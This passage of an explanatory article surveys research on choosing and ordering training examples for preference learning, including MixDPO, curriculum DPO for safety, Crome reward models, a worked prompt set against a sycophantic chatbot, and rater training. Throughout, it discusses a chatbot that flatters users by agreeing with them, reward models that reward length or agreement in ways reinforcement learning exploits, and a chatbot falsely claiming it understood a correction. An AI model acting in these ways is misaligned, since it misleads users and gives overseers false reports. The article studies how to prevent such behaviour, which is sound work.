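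Instead of discarding the closest pairs, their method, MixDPO, changes how the model learns from them. It trains on the other pairs with DPO, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then trains the model to copy the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. This last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which ignores the rejected answers. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
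|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 3.73% | 10.19% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Gao and colleagues' selection | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

The percentages are win rates against versions of GPT-4, and an AI judge scored all three benchmarks. MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B, another open model, it beat DPO on all three, though by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard.

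The method works only within a narrow range of cut-offs. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 1, so that the model copied answers from about 19,000 pairs, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.42% to 6.48%. At a cut-off of 1.5 it was 3.80%, about the same as before preference training. When the model copied the preferred answers from every pair, with no DPO training, the rate was 0.27%.

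So the experiments do not show that close pairs in general become useful under supervised fine-tuning. A short final round of copying may also have helped for another reason, such as making answers shorter, an effect the team mentions. When the team swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, the win rate fell to 8.72%. This suggests that the choice of pairs matters, but the swap changed both stages of training, so it does not show whether the closest pairs are good for copying or just bad for DPO.

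Pang and colleagues blame the harm from close pairs on likelihood displacement, but their own data cast doubt on this. They used a separate language model to measure how far apart the two answers were in meaning, and pairs with small rating gaps tended to be further apart. They found this counterintuitive and suspected a limitation of that model, but two good answers can easily take different approaches, as the explanations of the greatest common divisor do. When the team removed the pairs with the highest CHES scores, the results were worse than those of DPO on the full dataset. Unreliable labels could explain the harm from close pairs without any displacement.

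### Putting the easy pairs first

Researchers have also kept the hard pairs but trained on them later. Pang and colleagues found that DPO worked better with pairs sorted from large rating gaps to small ones than with pairs in random order. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested easy-to-hard orders on models whose developers or users had removed the built-in safeguards.

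The team started with 92,840 pairs from two popular safety datasets and had an AI judge check each one. In the first dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had picked the safer of two answers even when both were harmful. In the second, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had judged helpfulness. Most pairs therefore had two unsafe answers or two safe ones, much like the pairs that made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less. Only 10,931 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, and the team trained on those.

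Their measure of difficulty depends on the model. The model first answers the prompt itself. Another program then turns this answer ŷ, the safe answer y₊ and the unsafe answer y₋ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the margin is

$$m = \cos(\hat y, y_+) - \cos(\hat y, y_-)$$

where cos is a measure of similarity that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.5 and the pair is easy. With the similarities reversed, the margin is −0.5 and the pair is hard, although the two answers are just as different from each other.

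The team compared several ways of using this ranking, with three training runs for each. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over three sets of requests unlike those in training:

| Order of the pairs | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Fixed, from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
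| Random draws from a growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, each with a growing pool | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

A fixed easy-to-hard order reduced harmful answers by about 4 percentage points, and the team's full method reduced them by almost 14. The full method splits the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and updates DPO's reference model after each. Within a stage, it draws pairs from a pool that starts with the easiest and grows quickly at first, reaching about half of the pairs a quarter of the way through.

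A growing pool changes how often each pair is drawn as well as the order, because pairs that enter early have more chances to be drawn. In the version with a single pool, a pair at position d in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, is drawn about 2(1 − d) times as often as under random order. A pair a tenth of the way up the ranking is therefore drawn about 1.8 times as often, and a pair nine tenths of the way up about 0.2 times as often. The method nearly discards the hardest pairs, and some of its benefit may come from that. The team also did not test a hard-to-easy order, which would have shown whether the direction matters.

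The full method lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by a modest 0.9 to 3.0 points. On unseen pairs from the training datasets, it ranked the safe answer higher only slightly more often than random order did, so nearly all the benefit appeared on unfamiliar requests.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adapts Winston's mix of near misses and varied positive examples to reward models. It is designed for models that have learned to reward superficial features, such as length or formatting, because these features often accompany good answers in the training data.

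A large language model first lists the features that should decide an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one feature while leaving the rest unchanged, which automates the kind of change made by moving the posts of the arch together. Each original answer is paired with its rewrite, and the better one is labelled as preferred.

Crome also adds pairs labelled as ties. The obvious way to make one is to change only an irrelevant feature, for example by paraphrasing an answer, but paraphrases can change the content by accident. The main version of Crome leaves both answers as they are and changes the question. Under "What is the capital of Peru?", the answers that give 12 and 6 as the greatest common divisor are equally useless. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

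$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

When two answers are labeled as a tie, the reward model's loss is lowest, at 0.69, if it scores them equally, and rises to 1.13 if the scores differ by 2. A reward model that preferred longer answers would give different scores to tied answers of different lengths, and training would correct it. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which irrelevant features the model has picked up.

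The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback with and without these additions. They also compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial pairs in a less targeted way. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
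| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

For the largest model, most of the gain over ordinary training came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. On the hardest chat questions, RRM did better than Crome (69.2% against 65.8%). The team also tested a version of the largest model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that kept the input's meaning.

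Crome's reward models were also better at choosing among many answers. A language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a Crome reward model and an ordinary one each picked an answer. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22%. The rest were ties.

Every version that added ties did better than the one that only changed the decisive features. Ties made by changing the question worked best on RewardBench. On the reworded inputs, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping the rejected answer's style. Srivastava and colleagues did not test ties without near misses, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

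Nearly identical answers are probably less risky for a reward model than for a language model trained with DPO. A reward model gives answers scores rather than probabilities, so training it can't shift probability to a third answer. Crome's results are consistent with this, but the experiments used its reward models only to choose among finished answers, not to train a language model.

Even perfect one-feature rewrites would not fix the agreeable chatbot if every user in the data were right. A rewrite with the wrong divisor would also disagree with the user, while a rewrite with a mistake only in the working would still agree. Neither pair would be evidence against a reward for agreement.

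## What should a curriculum for human feedback look like?

The developer of the agreeable chatbot needs both better prompts and better-matched answers. The research so far suggests a six-step procedure for choosing them. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, often on other tasks, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|
| 1. List rival concepts that fit the current examples | Inferred from the theory of version spaces |
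| 2. Collect clear cases that vary in irrelevant features | Tested on people; inferred for language models |
| 3. Add near misses that conflict with each rival | Tested on the CoinRun agents and on the agreeable chatbot |
| 4. Add pairs of answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, labelled as ties | Ties tested on reward models, in Crome; inferred for DPO |
| 5. Choose the order by how the model learns: mixed for training, perhaps grouped within a prompt | Tested on small networks and on written answers; inferred for preference pairs |
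| 6. Test the model on fresh near misses, add any new rivals to the list, and repeat | Inferred |

Listing rival concepts is the hardest part, because the developer has to think of concepts they did not intend. They can start by looking for everything the current examples have in common. If every user in the set is right, polite and asking about arithmetic, "agree with polite users" and "agree about arithmetic" both belong on the list. A language model can help, as one did in Crome by naming the features that should determine an answer's quality.

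The procedure requires examples that are close together but have clear labels, and a near miss can meet both requirements. For example, raters may need a moment to check whether the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 6 or 12, but they will have no doubt once they have checked.

### A worked set for the chatbot

Suppose the chatbot should agree with users who are right and correct those who are wrong. The table gives eleven prompts with their preferred answers. In the first nine rows, the rejected answer takes the opposite side in nearly the same words. Each rival interpretation of the preferences fits all the rows above the one that rules it out.

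| | The user | Preferred answer | Rival ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinks the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12 | Yes, it's 12. | Always correct the user |
| 2 | thinks it is 6 | No, it's 12. | Always agree |
| 3 | thinks the greatest common divisor of 90 and 24 is 6 | Yes, it's 6. | Accept 12 and reject 6 |
| 4 | teaches maths and is certain that the answer for 84 and 36 is 6 | No, it's 12. | Correct mistakes, except by users who sound expert or sure |
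| 5 | apologises for being bad at maths and suggests 12 | Yes, it's 12. | Agree with users who are right, unless they sound unsure |
| 6 | points out that 84 = 14 × 6 and 36 = 6 × 6, and concludes that it is 6 | Both products are right, but 12 divides both numbers too. | Correct mistakes, except by users who show their working |
| 7 | insists on 6 after the chatbot has correctly said 12 | It's still 12. | Give in when the user objects |
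| 8 | suggests 12 after the chatbot has wrongly said 6 | You're right, it's 12. | Never give in |
| 9 | thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia | No, it's Canberra. | Correct mistakes only in arithmetic |
| 10 | finds geometry more beautiful than algebra | Tie: one answer shares this taste and the other prefers algebra. | Put truth first, but otherwise agree |
| 11 | thinks the answer for 84 and 36 is 6 | Tie: one correction is short, and the other is longer with the same content. | Prefer longer answers |

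Row 10 is a tie between an answer that agrees with the user and one that does not, since nobody can be right or wrong about the beauty of geometry. The tie pushes the value that a reward model places on agreement towards zero, which the first nine pairs may not do. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a true answer and 1 point for an agreeing one. When a user is wrong, the true answer scores 2 and the agreeing one scores 1, so the model ranks the first nine pairs correctly. But when two answers are equally true, the agreeing one still gets an extra point, and reinforcement learning would exploit that.

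Using the table as it stands would also teach some new mistakes. Its only maths teacher is wrong, so "correct mistakes, and correct all maths teachers" fits every row. Its only apologetic user is right, so "correct mistakes, except those of apologetic users" fits too. The developer can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide whether each prompt has each irrelevant feature, regardless of whether the user is right. If half the users are right and half are maths teachers, the chance that none of twenty prompts has a maths teacher who is right is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

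These counts suit a learner that rules out a rival hypothesis after one conflicting example. A neural network adjusts its weights only a little after each example, so each row stands for a family of prompts. No experiment shows how large these families should be. Each family should cover many subjects, because corrections about capital cities did not carry over to questions about divisors, and a system that learns a reward function needs varied environments.

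Suppose a user tells the trained chatbot that 84 − 36 = 48 and 48 ÷ 4 = 12, so the answer is 12. The answer is right, but the method works only by luck. For 20 and 8, it gives 3 when the answer is 4. If the chatbot praises the method, the developer has found a new rival rule, "check only the final number", and can write a family of prompts against it. Once those prompts are in the training data, the next test needs new ones, because the model may have learned only the old ones.

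### Questions that people can answer

The labels come from people, who answer unreliably when two options are nearly equal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible, a correct answer to whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, even gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

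Bıyık and colleagues instead score a question Q by its information gain:

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

Here q is the person's answer, w is a candidate set of reward weights, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, H is 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if the choice is certain. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidates. The best question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

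Suppose a reward learner has two equally likely candidates, a reward for truth and a reward for agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better answer 95% of the time if the rewards differ by 3, and 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. Three questions then score as follows:

| Question | Learner's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right, answers differ by 3 | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
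| User is wrong, answers differ by 3 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| User is wrong, answers differ by 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |

A question with a clear answer is easy and useless when the user is right, but when the user is wrong, it is about a hundred times as useful as a near-tie.

In four simulated tasks, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. But the team counted wrong answers only for the simulated users, whose choices followed the formula the learner assumed. The study therefore doesn't show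 how many fewer wrong answers people give when the questions are easier.

Adding an "about equal" response reduced wrong answers further in the simulations. With the team's settings, the model predicts that people will choose "about equal" 46% of the time when the options are identical and 10% when their rewards differ by 3. These responses could also provide some of the ties the procedure needs.

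A learner can use the same score to decide when to stop asking questions. The developer sets a minimum score for each question, and the learner stops when no question reaches its minimum. If the minimum is 0.1 bits, only the clear question about the mistaken user is worth asking.

Information gain only measures how well a question separates the candidates the learner already has. If "defer to experts" is not among them, a question about the maths teacher scores no higher for being able to expose it, so the developer still has to list the rival candidates.

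Raters can also compare answers on one quality at a time. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that scores each answer on ten named qualities, such as truthfulness and verbosity, and weights the scores to suit the prompt. It uses information gain to choose which quality to ask about for which pair of answers. The quality scores became more accurate faster than with random questions, but the predictions of overall preferences were no better. An AI judge supplied the labels, so it is unclear how well people can judge each quality separately. For the chatbot, such questions could show whether raters who preferred an answer that agreed with the user also believed it was true.

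### Training the people who give feedback

Step-by-step guidance helped people choose better examples for a simulated robot, and training can also help them give better rewards. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, twenty novices taught a robot arm to reach a point. They used a slider to set a reward for each of eight combinations of a position and a movement, the fewest from which this learner can work out its weights.

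All the novices then practised, but only half saw a second bar with the ideal reward next to their own. The practice varied the direction of the movement, then the distance from the target, then the size of the movement, and finally all three at once. Some of the lessons were counterintuitive. The ideal reward ignored the direction of a movement, whereas the people who trained virtual dogs rewarded steps in the right direction. A single large movement that took the arm straight to the target earned a very low reward because the reward function penalized large movements.

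The guided novices' errors in setting rewards fell by 83% on the skill they had practised, and the error in the robot's path fell by 89%. When they then taught the arm to reach a line, which they had not practised, their errors in setting rewards fell by 64%, a clear improvement. The robot's error fell by 70%, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The group that practised without the second bar did not improve significantly on either skill.

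*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes attempts to make people's choices fit the formula that a reward learner assumes. Participants learned the rules and point values of a delivery game, then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge routes by total reward and others by regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions. They displayed the relevant number beside each route, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. They changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

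| Method | Target | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Reward sums | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Reward sums | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Reward sums | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Reward sums | Slightly | Yes |
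| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The groups shown the numbers had about 40 people each, but the groups for the other methods had only nine or ten. The results in the last column come from comparing learning curves by eye. Displaying the number is also impractical outside a laboratory, because it requires knowing the true reward. Rewording the question is easy, but its effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to favour a third formula moved people significantly towards regret instead.

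Steering people like this could distort what they tell the system they want. The researchers aim to change only how people express their wishes, but they told participants what everything in the game was worth, so the experiments can't show whether this works for real wishes. A chatbot's raters have their own views, and if they learn to judge only immediate outcomes, they may mark down a clarifying question they would otherwise have valued.

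In the failed attempt with reward sums, training made people's choices fit the assumed formula better, but the reward learned from those choices got worse. The team attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from reward sums. Whatever the cause, developers shouldn't judge such training by how well the choices fit the formula. It would be better to train one chatbot on feedback from trained raters and another on feedback from untrained ones, then ask a separate group of people which chatbot they prefer.

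### Learners that show what they have understood

As on the threshold task, a learner can learn faster from a teacher who knows the target than by asking its own questions. A question that splits the candidates in half gives the learner 1 bit. A lopsided question might rule out three quarters of them, which gives 2 bits, but the learner can't know in advance which answer it will get, so it gains only 0.81 bits on average. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that is sure to rule out three quarters of the candidates.

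This advantage shrinks when several people teach without seeing each other's lessons. Suppose 16 rules fit what Ana has taught a robot, and Ben then teaches it something that leaves only four. Ana doesn't know this, so she may choose a comparison that eliminates only the same 12, which teaches the robot nothing.

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027; released August 2026), the robot brings Ana up to date before her turn with an "understanding statement": it shows her two arrangements of a table and marks the one it believes is better. It can choose a statement that summarizes its own beliefs, or one that corrects as much as possible of Ana's mistaken view of what it still has to learn. With a correcting statement, the robot would tell her about Ben's lesson.

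In simulations with four alternating teachers, Mirenzi and Admoni counted the rounds of teaching the learner needed to come close to the true reward. The number grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward:

| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 |
| Teachers who don't know what the others taught | 1.1 |
| Teachers who receive correcting statements | 0.95 |
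| Teachers who always know what the learner knows | 0.8 |

Summaries helped when the reward had 10 features, but not when it had 20 or more.

The effects were smaller with real teachers. In an online simulation, 101 people taught a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended up closer to the true reward with correcting statements than with no statements (by 0.30 standard deviations) or with summaries (by 0.24). The simulated teacher's lessons also contributed to this result. When only the improvement from people's own lessons is counted, correcting statements still did better than no statements, but their advantage over summaries was too small to rule out chance.

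A company's raters are in much the same position as Ana, since each sees only a small part of what the chatbot has learned. But the robot's statements were reliable because a program calculated them directly from its beliefs, whereas a chatbot may say it has understood a correction when it hasn't.

Teachers can easily be fooled about whether a learner is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and quick responses made it seem to be learning. Teachers responded by exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing, to no effect. A chatbot's answers to new near misses are better evidence of learning than its assurances that it has understood.

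### Whose preferences to learn first

When users want different things, the order in which a system learns to satisfy them can matter. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, propose CurriPO, a method for systems that give each user a personalized model. It starts after the developer has collected comparisons from every user and trained a separate reward model for each. CurriPO therefore helps a developer decide whose reward model to use first, but not whom to ask for comparisons first.

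The method saves a copy of the system after each stage of training and scores every copy with every user's reward model. It sets aside users whom no copy serves tolerably well. It then picks the remaining user with the lowest score and continues training from the copy that suits that user best. In the end, each user receives the copy that their reward model scores highest.

Kim and Choi tested this on simulated running robots. In one test with 12 simulated users who wanted different speeds, average satisfaction was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best alternative, which trained a separate system for each user from the same starting point, reached 0.39. Much of the benefit came from the order. When they shuffled the order for users who were hard to satisfy, satisfaction fell from 0.61 to 0.43 for a target speed of 2, and from 0.45 to 0.13 for a target speed of 5. A robot that can already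 run fairly fast has less left to learn before it can run very fast.

The argument may be weaker for chatbots. These robots started with no skills, while a language model can already produce many styles of answer before preference training begins. Many users also share one chatbot, and training it on each group's preferences in turn could leave it with only the last group's, much as models that learned two number formats one after the other kept the one they saw last.

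### When words work better than examples

Some concepts are easier to describe than to demonstrate. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people in an online game where the learner collected shapes, some of which added a point while others subtracted one. Only the teacher could see these values, so the learner couldn't directly work out the rule behind them. Some teachers sent chat messages, and others played the level themselves while the learner watched.

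In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, words and demonstrations both worked for simple rules based on one feature, such as shape. For more complicated rules, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", learners understood more from words. Those who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple. Most teachers in the second experiment demonstrated by just playing for the highest score. They found this easy, but their learners found the harder rule difficult to work out.

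The second experiment also hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers, who then saw only which objects were good. For these teachers, words worked much worse, because they could only refer to particular objects, for example by their position on the screen, which didn't help the learner in the next level. Demonstrations worked as well as before.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) shows the size of the effect in an earlier version of the game. When teachers saw everything, learners averaged 100 points with messages and 98 with demonstrations. When teachers saw only the values, learners averaged 59 with messages and 105 with demonstrations. Players with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from these teachers gave practically no benefit.

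The instruction "Agree only with users who are right" states the rule in seven words, while the eleven prompts in the table still fit other rules. AI companies have begun to rely more on written instructions, and to give reasons as well as rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

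In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The company argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

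Giving a reason with feedback can rule out rival interpretations that nobody has listed. If a chatbot should correct mistakes because users will act on its answers, it should also correct confident users, experts and people who reach the right number by a faulty method. The insecure-code experiments offer some support, since a legitimate reason in the request prevented the broad misalignment.

But Sumers and colleagues' learners were people, who shared a language and a set of obvious features with their teachers. A model may not have the same concepts as its developers. It might, for instance, treat "right" as "what most people believe", and both readings would give the same answer in most conversations. To tell them apart, developers need an example in which a user repeats a popular misconception, such as the claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon.
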